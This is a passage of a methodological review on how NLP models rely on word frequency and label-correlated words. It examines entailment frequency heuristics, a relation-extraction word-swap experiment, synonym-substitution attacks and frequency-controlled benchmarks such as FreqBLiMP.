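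T = (number of times the model predicts the label) / (number of times the label is correct)

and compared all examples containing a biased word with those where the biased word contributed most. On DuQM, T was higher in the second group by about 0.07 for words tied to "no match" and 0.06 for words tied to "match". On OPPO it was higher by 0.26 for "match" words, although only about 160 pairs per model fell into that group. For "no match" words on OPPO, it was slightly lower.

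Du and colleagues attribute the exception to a second shortcut. Models tend to answer "match" when two questions share most of their words and "no match" when they share few. To reduce this effect, they looked only at OPPO pairs with nearly identical wording. Among questions at most one edit apart, T for "no match" was 0.086 higher on average when a biased word contributed most. Among questions up to five edits apart, the difference was 0.022.

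This suggests that word overlap had hidden the effect. BERT's T rose from 0.74 to 0.83 in the closest pairs, still below the correct value of 1. BERT was giving too few "no match" answers, presumably because of the overlap, and the biased words brought it nearer to the correct number. The words influenced the model, but T is not evidence that they did any harm.

Harm is easier to see in accuracy. In *No More Distractions*, a small model called ELECTRA-small did worse on unaltered SNLI test items where a word appeared with a label other than its usual one. Accuracy fell from 96% to 71% for "friends" and from 100% to 75% for "asleep", but didn't fall for "tv".

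Gururangan and colleagues did something similar without choosing particular words. They called a test item "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if not. The best of three inference models from that time scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

The link to frequency is harder to establish for single words. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) ranked words by LMI and checked where the words that most influenced BERT's predictions fell in the ranking. On MNLI, the most influential word was in the top 5% of the ranking in 25% of examples, and at least one of the three most influential words was in the top 5% in 66%. On FEVER, the figures were 11% and 31%. They interpreted this as a strong preference for words at the top of the ranking. But LMI gives more weight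 to frequent words, so the top consists largely of function words, numbers and punctuation, which make up much of any text. A word chosen at random would often come from the top as well.

### Relative frequency as a clue to entailment

A large language model can attempt natural language inference from a prompt with a few worked examples, so its shortcuts don't have to come from a labelled training set. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn one such shortcut from ordinary text. They suggested that a model tends to classify a premise as entailing a hypothesis when the hypothesis, ignoring any names in it, is more frequent than the premise. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", and "contains" is the more common expression. The second statement does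 not entail the first, and the frequency rule gives the right answer there too.

The whiskey sentences come from Levy/Holt, a dataset in which each sentence has one predicate (roughly, a verb phrase) linking two things. McKenna and colleagues used its directional part, where every pair of sentences appears in both orders, once labelled as entailment and once not. Counted over whole pairs, each word therefore occurs equally often with each label, so its biased degree would be one half and its PMI and LMI would be zero.

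The frequency rule nevertheless predicts the labels well. McKenna and colleagues took general frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books and set aside the third of pairs where the two frequencies were roughly equal. Of the rest, 972 agreed with the rule and 220 didn't, so a program that used only word frequency would get 82% of them right. The rule is much less useful on RTE-1, an older dataset with more varied sentences, where 286 pairs agreed with it and 247 didn't.

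LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B all scored about 10 points lower on the Levy/Holt pairs that broke the rule, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. PaLM, the best of them, fell from 63.3 to 53.0.

The average drop grew to 16 points when McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders such as "location X". They think names let a model use facts memorized in training, and that without names it has only the predicates to use, so frequency matters more. If a model has memorized that the hypothesis is true, it tends to predict "entailment" whatever the premise is. This *attestation bias* had by far the larger effect. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the pairs where relying on memory gave the right answer and 10.8 on the others.

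Another experiment changed the text further by pairing each hypothesis with a random premise. Almost none of the new pairs should be entailments, so nearly every "entailment" answer is a mistake. When placeholders replaced the names, LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM gave that answer 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as often, respectively, if the hypothesis was the more frequent statement. This is better evidence than the split because the random premises largely break the usual link between frequency and the correct answer. When the researchers checked the random pairs by hand, 9.6% were real entailments. Such pairs are probably more common when the hypothesis is vague and frequent, so a few of the extra "entailment" answers may have been correct.

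McKenna and colleagues trace the bias to pretraining, since LLaMA and PaLM had received no other training. The prompt might also have contributed to it. Its worked examples correctly showed that driving to the mall entails going to the mall but that going doesn't entail driving, so the valid inference ran from a rarer verb to a more common one.

A more limited test of GPT-4 found a difference in the same direction. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 74.6 on the pairs that followed the rule and 69.7 on those that broke it. Always answering "entailment" would have scored 66.7 on both.

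### What fine-tuning adds

Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, asked whether fine-tuning makes models rely on frequency even more. They first measured the general frequency of the verbs in four inference datasets. Dividing their average for hypotheses by their average for premises gives these ratios:

| Dataset | Entailment pairs | Non-entailment pairs |
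|---|---|---|
| Entailment graphs | 5.8 | 0.30 |
| Levy/Holt | 2.4 | 0.78 |
| RTE | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| MNLI | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The difference is in the same direction in all four, but its size varies. A few very common verbs can dominate an average like this, and the 2% difference for entailment pairs in RTE might mean nothing.

In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce attestation bias by training models on counterfactual statements, which they couldn't judge from memory. They built the training pairs from entailment graphs, which record which predicates follow from which. In this data, the average hypothesis verb is nearly six times as frequent as the average premise verb when the answer is "entailment", and less than a third as frequent when it isn't. A model that stops relying on memory could therefore learn to rely on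 word frequency instead.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman then split Levy/Holt into a *frequency-consistent* part, where the more frequent statement is the one that follows, and a *frequency-adversarial* part, where it isn't. The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC), where 50 is about chance on balanced labels.

| Model | Consistent, before | Adversarial, before | Consistent, after | Adversarial, after |
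|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Before fine-tuning on the entailment-graph data, every model already did 8 to 14 points worse on the adversarial part. After fine-tuning, the gap was wider for all of them, and for LLaMA-3-8B it almost doubled, from 12 points to 23.

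However, all the models stayed above chance on the adversarial part. A model that followed frequency alone would get those pairs backwards and score well below 50. So these models' answers depend partly on which statement follows from which, and frequency can raise or lower their accuracy.

The gap widened for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral because fine-tuning brought large gains on the consistent part and very small ones on the adversarial part, which requires reasoning against the frequency pattern. DeepSeek's score on the adversarial part fell by about three points. In this table, fine-tuning mostly fails to improve the ability to reason from common statements to rare ones, whereas Cheng and colleagues conclude that it diminishes that ability.

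The results fit the conclusion better when the training data is RTE or MNLI. LLaMA-3-8B's score on the adversarial part fell to 57.5 after training on RTE and to 58.9 after MNLI, while its score on the consistent part stayed level or dropped slightly. DeepSeek's scores changed in much the same way. But these datasets have the weakest frequency patterns. If the models had learned those patterns, their scores on the consistent part should have risen, and they hardly did. Perhaps fine-tuning made the models slightly worse in general, and relying on frequency kept their scores on the consistent part from falling as far.

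Cheng and colleagues also compared the verbs in right and wrong answers. On entailment pairs that LLaMA-3-8B got right, the hypothesis led the premise in average frequency by 48.6 on their scale. On those it got wrong, the lead was 7.4 before fine-tuning, and afterwards the premise was ahead by 45.7. DeepSeek showed no such contrast before fine-tuning, with leads of 45.6 when it was right and 44.3 when it was wrong. Only after fine-tuning did its errors cluster on pairs that ran against the pattern. (These averages are also hard to square with the frequency counts for the dataset. The average hypothesis frequency in entailment pairs was 24.3 there, but DeepSeek's right and wrong answers average 65.8 and 52.6. The two analyses presumably used different portions of Levy/Holt.)

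### Why frequency is partly a legitimate guide

Someone who knew neither of two verbs would do well to guess that the more common one is the conclusion, because entailments often run from the specific to the general, and general terms tend to be more frequent. If X whispers to Y, then X talks to Y, and people write "talk" far more often than "whisper". Cheng and colleagues compared the frequencies of verb pairs from WordNet, a database that records which words are more general than others. The general verbs were about three times as frequent as the specific ones, at 12.2 against 4.1 on their scale.

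The same tendency produces some of the single-word correlations. Gururangan and colleagues found "animal" among the strongest cues for entailment in SNLI, because crowdworkers changed "dog" to "animal" to write a sentence that had to be true. They point out that a dog really is an animal. Removing such examples might keep a model from learning a kind of inference it needs.

Still, frequency is an imperfect proxy for generality. Among the related verbs that Cheng and colleagues found in entailment pairs from Levy/Holt, the hypotheses contained 92 general verbs and 65 specific ones. Some general words are also rare. "Rex is a dog" entails "Rex is a canid", but the frequency rule predicts no entailment because "canid" is rarer than "dog". Negation also reverses the direction of entailment, so "X didn't talk" entails "X didn't whisper".

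*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) offers indirect evidence on whether models track generality itself or only word frequency. It tested whether models can tell which of two related words is more general, for example by reversing "animal" and "dog" and checking whether the answer reversed too. The models handled the relation better in the specific-to-general direction. This could result from an uneven understanding of generality or from a bias towards ending on the more common word.

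*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) compared two senses of "may" and "must", such as "may" for possibility and "may" for permission. Models' preferences matched how often each sense is normally used only when no context settled the meaning. This resembles what McKenna and colleagues saw when they hid the names, and it suggests that models often rely on frequency when better information is missing.

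### What comparing two halves can't settle

The main weakness of the Levy/Holt split is that its two parts contain different predicate pairs. If "consists chiefly of" and "contains" follow the frequency rule in one order, they also follow it in the other, so both versions belong in the consistent part. The pairs in the adversarial part may be harder, for example because an entailment towards a rarer expression tends to involve unusual vocabulary or a less obvious connection.

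Labelling errors would also make the adversarial part look harder than it is. Most correctly labelled pairs follow the rule, so a wrong label usually moves a pair from the consistent part to the adversarial one. If 5% of the labels were wrong in the pairs that McKenna and colleagues used, about 50 of the 220 adversarial pairs would be mislabelled, compared with fewer than 1% of the consistent ones. Even a perfect model would then be marked wrong on nearly a quarter of the adversarial pairs. Labelling errors would have the same effect on SNLI items in which "friends" appears with an unusual label, and on the "hard" items of Gururangan and colleagues.

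Small sample sizes are another problem. With 220 pairs, an AUC of around 65 has a margin of error of roughly 7 points. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many pairs were in each of their two parts.

The before-and-after comparison is more convincing, because the test pairs stay the same while the model changes. A fixed difference in difficulty could make the gap grow only if the adversarial part had so many doubtful labels that training couldn't raise the score. But LLaMA-3-70B scored 70.6 on it, so LLaMA-3-8B, at 62.5 after fine-tuning, had room to improve and didn't. Much of what the smaller model learned from the entailment graphs was therefore probably the frequency pattern, or the step from specific to general that usually goes with it.

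The split can't separate those two explanations, and no one seems to have repeated it on the much stronger models of 2026. To separate the explanations, a test would have to change the words so that only how common they are varies, while the relation between the two statements stays the same.

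## Replacing frequent words with infrequent ones: the relation-extraction experiment

A word swap compares each sentence with an edited copy, so differences in difficulty between sentences don't affect the comparison, but anything else the edit changes can. A relation-extraction experiment from 2020 is a good case study because it has a clear result that is hard to interpret.

In *Can Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models Lead to Perfect NLP?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) replaced common words in test sentences with rarer ones and found that BERT made more mistakes. (This is an earlier version of the paper with the "airport" example, whose final version lists Li and Chen first.) They took the extra mistakes as evidence of selection bias in the training data. The scores are now out of date, but anyone who runs a similar test today faces the same problems in interpreting the results.

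### The swap and the scores

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on two datasets, Wiki80 and TACRED. They made at most five passes through the training data and used the same settings in every experiment. Wiki80 contains Wikipedia sentences that were labelled automatically using a database of known facts, after which crowdworkers removed the mislabelled ones. TACRED has 106,264 sentences and 42 labels, one of which means "no relation".

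The score is micro F1, which pools the answers for all relations. It combines precision (the share of the relations the model names that are correct) with recall (the share of the true relations it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On Wiki80, where every sentence has exactly one of the 80 relations, this F1 score is the same as accuracy. On TACRED, a correct "no relation" answer doesn't count toward the score, which makes the scores look low. BERT's F1 is 67.5, but it's 87.7 if "no relation" is treated like any other label.

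To build the de-biased test sets, Zhang and colleagues replaced high-frequency tokens with low-frequency ones. BERT's F1 fell from 86.2 to 80.2 on Wiki80 and from 67.5 to 64.7 on TACRED. If the de-biased Wiki80 test set has 5,600 sentences, as in their other swap tests, BERT made about 340 more mistakes on it than the roughly 770 it made on the original, an increase far too large to be due to chance.

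These figures are averages over whole test sets, though, and the paper doesn't report how many sentences the swap changed. The 6-point drop on Wiki80 could mean that the swap changed every sentence, or that it changed only 40% of them and the score on those fell by 15 points. So the smaller drop on TACRED might mean that BERT relied less on frequent words there, or only that fewer sentences contained one.

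### How much the remedy recovered

Zhang and colleagues also tried masking tokens according to their frequency as a remedy. Masking replaces a word with a placeholder during training, so the model has to label the sentence from the remaining words. They left very common words such as "the", "when" and "none" unmasked.

| | Wiki80 | TACRED |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, original test set | 86.2 | 67.5 |
| BERT, de-biased test set | 80.2 | 64.7 |
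| BERT with masking, original test set | 85.3 | 67.4 |
| BERT with masking, de-biased test set | 84.3 | 67.1 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 68% | 86% |
| Cost on the original test set | 0.9 points | 0.1 points |

Masking regained 4.1 of the 6.0 points lost on Wiki80 and 2.4 of the 2.8 lost on TACRED. But it also lowered the Wiki80 score on the original sentences by 0.9 points, so whether it helps overall depends on the text the model is used on. By these figures, masking raises the overall score on Wiki80 if more than about 18% of the sentences resemble the swapped ones, since 0.9/(0.9 + 4.1) = 0.18. On TACRED, the break-even point is about 4%.

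The drops in score are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues give one figure for each combination of model and test set and don't report how much it varies between training runs. A drop of 0.1 points could easily be noise, and even 0.9 might be.

### Which words did they replace?

The paper doesn't state how frequent a word had to be to count as "high-frequency", or where the replacements came from. It also doesn't mention checking whether the labels were still correct after the swap.

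The team's code repository answers part of this. In the README for zjunlp's *DiagnoseRE* (zjunlp is the group's account on the code-sharing site GitHub), the first step is a script that picks words for each relation by TF-IDF. This is a standard score for how characteristic a word is of a document. If all the sentences for one relation count as a single document, the usual formula is

score = (occurrences with this relation) × log(number of relations / number of relations the word occurs with)

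In the invented training set with 20 relations, "airport" occurs in 450 transport-hub sentences. Suppose it also occurs with nine other relations. Its score for the hub relation is 450 × ln(20/10), or about 312. "City" occurs in 100 hub sentences but also with all the other relations, so it scores zero. "Aerodrome" occurs four times, only with the hub relation, and scores about 12.

This method picks words that are both frequent and concentrated in one relation, which is a better way to find cues a model might have learned than picking words by frequency alone. But a drop in score would then be evidence about words tied to a label, not about frequent words in general.

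After running the script, users may need to edit the list by hand. In the code instructions, zjunlp warns that some of the chosen words are part of the relation's meaning, such as "father" and "mother" for the parent relation, and that masking them would change what the sentence means. By that standard, "airport", the paper's main example of a misleading shortcut, should probably be removed too.

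According to the README, the next script produces the de-biased sentences by *masking* the listed words. Its help text also refers to "substitution" rules, so it may be able to insert other words instead. If the published scores came from masked test sentences, they would measure how well BERT does without the listed words and wouldn't be evidence about rare words.

The paper is also inconsistent about the remedy. It describes the remedy as masking, but the discussion of the results calls it "re-weighting" and attributes the improvement to re-sampling. The repository contains a separate training script that weights sentences based on the word list. Re-weighting leaves every word visible and changes how much each sentence counts. For example, counting each of the 50 hub sentences without "airport" nine times would give them as much total weight as the 450 hub sentences with it. The model could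 still use "airport", but it would benefit more than before from learning something else as well. It isn't clear which method recovered the 68% and 86%.

Under either method, the repository uses the same word list to alter the test sentences and to adjust the training, so the training adjusts for exactly the words that the test removes. If the published scores came from this procedure, they show that the remedy works for known cues but are much weaker evidence that it would help with unlisted ones.

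### A swap that ignored frequency also hurt

Zhang and colleagues ran another test that offers a useful comparison. They replaced the words between the two marked entities with similar words, without regard to frequency. The candidates came from WordNet, from lists of common fill-ins such as nationalities, and from RoBERTa, which suggested words for a blank in the sentence. Here are BERT's scores on this and the other altered test sets:

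| Test set | Wiki80 | TACRED |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.2 | 67.5 |
| Frequent words replaced with infrequent ones | 80.2 | 64.7 |
| Words between the entities replaced with similar ones | 81.6 | 60.4 |
| Entity names replaced with others of the same type | 78.4 | 57.8 |
| Words replaced by an attack designed to fool BERT | 52.9 | 37.7 |

On Wiki80, the similar-word swap lowered the score by 4.6 points, slightly less than the 6.0 points for the frequency swap. On TACRED, it lowered the score by 7.1 points, two and a half times as much as the frequency swap. Replacing words can therefore lower scores this much even when the words aren't chosen for their frequency, so the drop on the de-biased sets can't be attributed to frequency alone.

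The comparison isn't a proper control, because the two swaps changed different words, and probably different numbers of them. Synonyms also tend to be rarer than the words they replace, so the similar-word swap may have lowered frequency too. The comparison shows that other explanations are possible, but not how much each contributes.

Swapping the names lowered scores even more, by 7.8 and 9.7 points. This could matter for the frequency swap, because "airport" is often part of the hub's name. Changing "Toussaint Louverture International Airport" removes a frequent word and also produces an unfamiliar name. BERT relied heavily on names. It scored 66.5 on Wiki80 when given only the two names, compared with 52.4 when given the sentence with the names hidden.

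The fact that masking frequent words helped may not mean that those words caused the problem. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of BERT on additional sentences in which they had replaced only the entity names. This raised its Wiki80 score on the similar-word test from 81.6 to 85.7, recovering 4.1 of the 4.6 lost points, even though the test had changed other words. Evidently, training on altered text can help with alterations of a different kind. Masking might have helped for the same reason, by getting BERT used to damaged sentences.

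### Does the damage depend on how rare the new word is?

The attack in the table's last row is PWWS, which tries out synonyms (and other names) until it finds a combination that changes the model's answer. It also features in a study that measured word frequencies directly. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, compared four ways of putting synonyms into film reviews:

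- *Random* picks words at random and replaces them with random synonyms from WordNet.
- *Prioritized* also picks words at random, but chooses the synonym that most changes the model's confidence in the correct label.
- *Genetic* tries many combinations of similar words and keeps improving the most damaging ones.
- *PWWS* looks for both the most important words and the most damaging synonyms.

The table shows how the swaps affected RoBERTa, which had an accuracy of 93.4% on the original IMDb reviews. The frequencies are natural logarithms of training-set counts, so a difference of 1 means the counts differ by a factor of about 2.7.

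| Method | Log frequency of replaced words | Log frequency of substitutes | Accuracy after the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3% |
| Prioritized | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5% |
| Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0% |

All four methods replaced words with rarer ones, even the random method, which wasn't designed to fool the model. Some of the substitutes never occur in the training data. Even among those that do, the random substitutes had an average log frequency of only 4.4, making them about 25 times rarer than the words they replaced. Common words have many rare synonyms, so replacing words with synonyms without controlling for frequency usually means testing the model on rarer words.

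However, larger drops in word frequency didn't go with larger drops in accuracy. PWWS lowered frequency the least and accuracy the most, and the random swaps did the opposite. Random and prioritized swaps both replaced randomly chosen words, changed at most 20% of a review, and used about equally rare substitutes. Yet accuracy fell by about 6 points with random synonyms and by about 52 with the most damaging ones (prioritized swaps). The pattern was similar on SST-2, a set of short review excerpts, but the gap was smaller (about 8 points against 26).

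So rarity can't explain most of these attacks' effect. It might explain some or all of the 6-point drop from random swaps, but those swaps also put in wrong or awkward words. It's a little worrying that BERT also lost 6 points on the de-biased Wiki80 set. The tasks are different, so the match might be a coincidence, but the random-swap drop shows that quite ordinary synonym swaps can lower a model's score that much.

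Mozes and colleagues used the frequency pattern to build a detector, which replaces each rare word in a review with its most frequent near-synonym and flags the review if the model's confidence drops sharply. The same replacement raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the PWWS reviews from 41.0% to 75.4% and lowered it on unaltered reviews by only 0.2 points. This recovery doesn't show whether the errors came from rare words or from changed meaning, because replacing "odoriferous" with "sweet" restores the sentence's meaning as well as a common word.

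Mozes and colleagues also tried restricting the attacks to synonyms as frequent as the original words. This weakened the attacks substantially, which they attribute to the attacks having far fewer synonyms to choose from. The test, which they describe as preliminary, therefore doesn't clearly provide the frequency control that the relation-extraction experiment lacks.

### What else changes along with the frequency

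A swap can change the meaning of the sentence. The paper's example of an infrequent wording that BERT neglects is "train station", which isn't a synonym of "airport". Both can be hubs, so the label still holds, but the sentence now describes a different kind of place. Railway stations are nearly absent from the FewRel samples, so a model that fails on them may have had almost no chance to learn about them. That is a real selection bias, but it concerns which things the data covers rather than how they are worded. "Station" also isn't a rare word in ordinary text. Swapping "airport" for "aerodrome" would come much closer to testing the wording alone.

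WordNet is an unreliable source of substitutes because it groups synonyms by sense, and many words have several senses. In one of Mozes and colleagues' examples, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into one that was "impertinent" and "odoriferous". RoBERTa had been 99.9% confident that the original was positive. It labelled the new version negative with 56.3% confidence, which is hard to call a mistake. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four widely used substitution methods produce many substitutes that are ungrammatical or change the meaning, partly because methods based on WordNet ignore the differences between senses.

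Swapping words can also make a sentence unnatural. To illustrate their similar-word swap, Zhang and colleagues replace "Station" with "Stop" in a sentence about Penn Station in Baltimore. The relation is still clear, but people don't write "Penn Stop". If a model fails on that sentence, the cause may be that the phrase was missing from its training data, rather than that the model had learned to tie "station" to a label.

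A model may also do worse on rare words because it has trouble reading them, which would have nothing to do with biased labels. BERT has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so it reads most common words whole but has to assemble many rare ones from several pieces. Older models with a whole-word vocabulary can't read an unlisted word at all. This may be one reason why Mozes and colleagues' random swaps did more damage to older types of network. On IMDb, a convolutional network lost 13 points and an LSTM, which reads one word at a time, lost 18, while RoBERTa, which can build words from pieces, lost 6. The older networks were weaker in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

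Rare words are also harder for people, who read them more slowly and sometimes don't know them. If people also label fewer sentences correctly after a swap, part of the drop in the model's score comes from the test being harder. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well people did on their de-biased sets.

Tests that don't swap words can have these side effects too. In a survey of de-biased tests, Li and colleagues (a different Li) note that building such a test set often changes other features of the text, such as its syntax or even its meaning, along with the bias it is supposed to remove.

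### How often do synonym swaps go wrong?

TextFooler is probably the best-known attack of this kind. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and reported that its swaps preserve meaning and grammar. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking people how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved a text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

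TextFooler turned a "riveting" film and its "romantic ride" into a "baffling" film and a "sappy motorbike", and "great character interaction" into "gargantuan character interaction". A grammar checker found more errors after the swaps than before in half of TextFooler's texts. When the judges saw a mixture of real and altered sentences, they told them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

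Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. The new version accepted a substitute only if it was very close in meaning to the original word, the whole sentence stayed very similar, and the grammar checker found no new errors. Judges now agreed, on average, that the substitutions preserved the meaning. But the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews, and from 94.5% to 7.2% on SNLI.

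Stricter rules leave fewer words to try, so the success rate would have fallen somewhat even if all the banned swaps had been acceptable. The word-similarity rule had the largest effect. Removing it brought the success rate on the short reviews back up to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. Much of the attack's success depended on words that weren't close synonyms.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) were even more critical in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They examined four attacks on BERT and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the altered texts they analysed did not preserve the meaning. The share can be so high because attacks usually change several words, and one bad swap is enough to change a text's meaning. TextFooler changed about 19% of the words in the short reviews, or roughly four words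 in a sentence of 20. If half of all single swaps preserved the meaning, only about 6% of sentences with four swaps would keep theirs.

These figures don't carry over directly to the relation-extraction experiment, because attacks search for words that make the model fail, and words with the wrong meaning often do. Swapping words from a fixed list involves no such search. Zhang and colleagues checked 200 sentences from their other swapped sets, where they replaced names and similar words, and found only two wrong labels. Allowing for the small sample, the error rate in those sets was probably below 4%. For wrong labels to explain the whole 6-point drop on the de-biased Wiki80 set, at least 7% of its labels would have to be wrong. That seems unlikely for careful swaps, but nobody appears to have checked that set. Even correctly labeled sentences may be unnatural or hard to read.

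Gardner and colleagues considered a similar experiment but decided against it because they expected that automatically replacing words tied to a label with less correlated ones would make most of the inputs nonsensical. They tested models on single words instead. Their concern about automatic replacement doesn't rule out swaps that a person writes for a particular sentence.

### The new word can take over the old word's role

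Even a perfect synonym doesn't remove the correlation from the data. In the invented test set, "airport" appears in 45 hub sentences and five others. If "aerodrome" replaces it everywhere and the labels stay the same, "aerodrome" is now the word with a 90% hub share. (By Gardner and colleagues' result on edited data, an edit that never changes the label also leaves the correlations of the other words as they were.)

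This does no harm when the test is of an already trained model, because the model hasn't learned to link "aerodrome" with hubs in this way. It is a problem when developers train a model on swapped sentences and then test it on more of them. The model can learn the new word as a second cue, which will raise its score even though it relies on single words as much as before.

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on sentences that PWWS had altered. On TACRED, the retrained model scored 72.1 on altered sentences and 65.9 on the originals. Altered sentences shouldn't be easier than natural ones, so the model may have learned to recognise the words that PWWS substitutes most often. The altered sentences may also have come from easier originals, since the README suggests attacking only sentences that the model already gets right.

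### A recipe for a sound swap test

A better test needs control swaps. The relation-extraction experiment changed two things at once, because it removed a word tied to the label and put in a rarer one. To separate them, a tester can make four edited copies of every sentence. Two copies replace the word tied to the label, one with an equally common word and one with a much rarer word. The other two do the same to a different content word in the sentence. These are invented results for a model that scores 86% on the unedited sentences:

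| Word replaced | With an equally common word | With a much rarer word |
|---|---|---|
| The word tied to the label | 82% | 80% |
| Another content word | 85% | 83% |

Here, any swap lowers the score by 1 point, a rare replacement lowers it by 2 more, and losing the cue lowers it by another 3. Someone who ran only the swap that led to 80% might attribute the whole 6-point drop to the lost cue, which accounts for half of it.

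The copy that replaces another content word with a rare one is the frequency-matched control. It lowers word frequency by the same amount and leaves the cue in place. If a tester can afford only one control, it should be this one. Newer benchmarks often control frequency when their makers write the sentences, but for an existing dataset the steps could go like this:

1. **Choose the words before looking at the model's mistakes.** Count how often each word occurs in the training data and with which labels. Pick words that are both frequent and strongly tied to one label, and record their general frequency too. For the controls, pick words with little or no tie to the label that matter about as much to the meaning. If the control word is irrelevant padding, the cue will look more important than it is.

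2. **Write the replacements for each sentence.** A dictionary can suggest candidates, but a person should pick the one that fits the sense. "Aerodrome" is a reasonable replacement for "airport", and "train station" isn't. Leave names alone, or test them separately, because changing a name has effects of its own.

3. **Match the swaps.** The rare replacements for the cue and for the control word should lower frequency by about the same amount, say to within 0.3 points on the Zipf scale, which is a factor of two. They should also have the same part of speech and split into a similar number of tokens.

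4. **Use a reverse swap if there is no common synonym.** "Airport" doesn't have an equally common synonym, so one of the four copies may be impossible to write. The tester can instead take sentences that originally said "airfield" and put in "airport". If editing in itself confuses the model, its score should fall. If the model relies on "airport", its score on hub sentences should rise.

5. **Have people label the edited sentences.** They shouldn't see the original sentence or its label. Other judges can compare the two versions, but the question should be whether the meaning is the same. Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences "similar" just because they differ by only a few words. If one copy of a sentence fails, remove all its copies, so that every score still covers the same sentences.

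6. **Compare the model with people.** If people also make more mistakes with the rare words, the model's drop needs to be judged against theirs.

7. **Check the new words for correlations.** Count the labels that go with each replacement in the training data. It's also a good idea to use several different replacements for each cue, particularly if anyone is going to train on swapped sentences.

8. **Count changes in both directions, over several training runs.** Suppose that among 1,000 sentences, 50 go from right to wrong after a swap and 20 go from wrong to right. The drop is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6. Comparing two such drops roughly raises the margin to 2.3 points, so detecting a difference of 2 points takes several thousand sentences.

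9. **Keep some words back when testing a remedy.** If the training method uses a list of cue words, the test should include cues that aren't on the list. Report the score on the original test set as well, and include a model trained with random words masked. If random masking recovers as much as masking the frequent words, the remedy's success has little to do with frequency.

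## Frequency-controlled tests of recent language models

Researchers can also control word frequency when they write a test, instead of swapping words in existing sentences. Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 do this for models newer than BERT. Models score up to 3 percentage points lower with rare words than with common ones in a test of grammar, about 8 points lower in school mathematics, and 16 to 21 points lower in a test of very small models.

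A model may fail a word swap because it handles rare words badly, and the three tests are relevant to that explanation. They don't measure word-label correlation, the rival explanation, because they don't account for which labels a word appeared with in training.

### Grammar with rarer words

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) starts from BLiMP, a standard grammar test made up of minimal pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and one not, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". With rarer words, the same contrast becomes "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and "The jockeys antagonize these reformist".

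BLiMP covers 67 such contrasts. For each one, White and Arase generated 1,000 pairs in each of three frequency bands, with median Zipf values of 4.05 (common), 2.85 (rare) and 1.85 (very rare). The typical word in the very rare band occurs about once in 14 million words, about 160 times less often than the typical word in the common band. Only nouns, verbs and adjectives change. Each replacement must fit the grammar of its slot, for example by being countable or by referring to a living thing. The frequencies come from wordfreq, a public collection of word counts, not from the models' training data.

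The score uses a sentence's log probability,

LP(s) = Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

which adds up the log probability of each token given the tokens before it. A model gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher LP, so guessing scores 50%.

Rarer words made the sentences much less probable for every model. From the most common words to the rarest, log probability per word fell by 2.58 on average, which makes each word about 13 times less likely (assuming natural logarithms). Accuracy hardly moved:

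| Model | Common | Rare | Very rare | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6 | 77.5 | 76.0 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 78.3 | 77.2 | 76.4 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.7 | 75.1 | 73.9 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.3 | 76.9 | 75.7 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.9 | 75.3 | 74.5 | −1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5 | 78.1 | 77.7 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1 | 78.2 | 77.5 | −0.6 |

Both can be true because the rare words usually appear in both sentences of a pair, so the penalty cancels out. A fall of 2.58 per word adds up to about 20 over an eight-word sentence, but the acceptable sentence's average lead over the other shrank only from 2.70 in the common band to 2.62 in the very rare band. The Gemma 4 models, released in 2026, are the newest in the test, and the larger one lost the most.

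Rewriting the test lowered scores about as much as making its words rare. The words in the common band are roughly as frequent as those in the original BLiMP, but six of the seven models scored lower on the common band than on the original, with a median drop of 1.6 points. Their scores dropped mostly on different contrasts from the ones that rare words affect.

### Where the losses are

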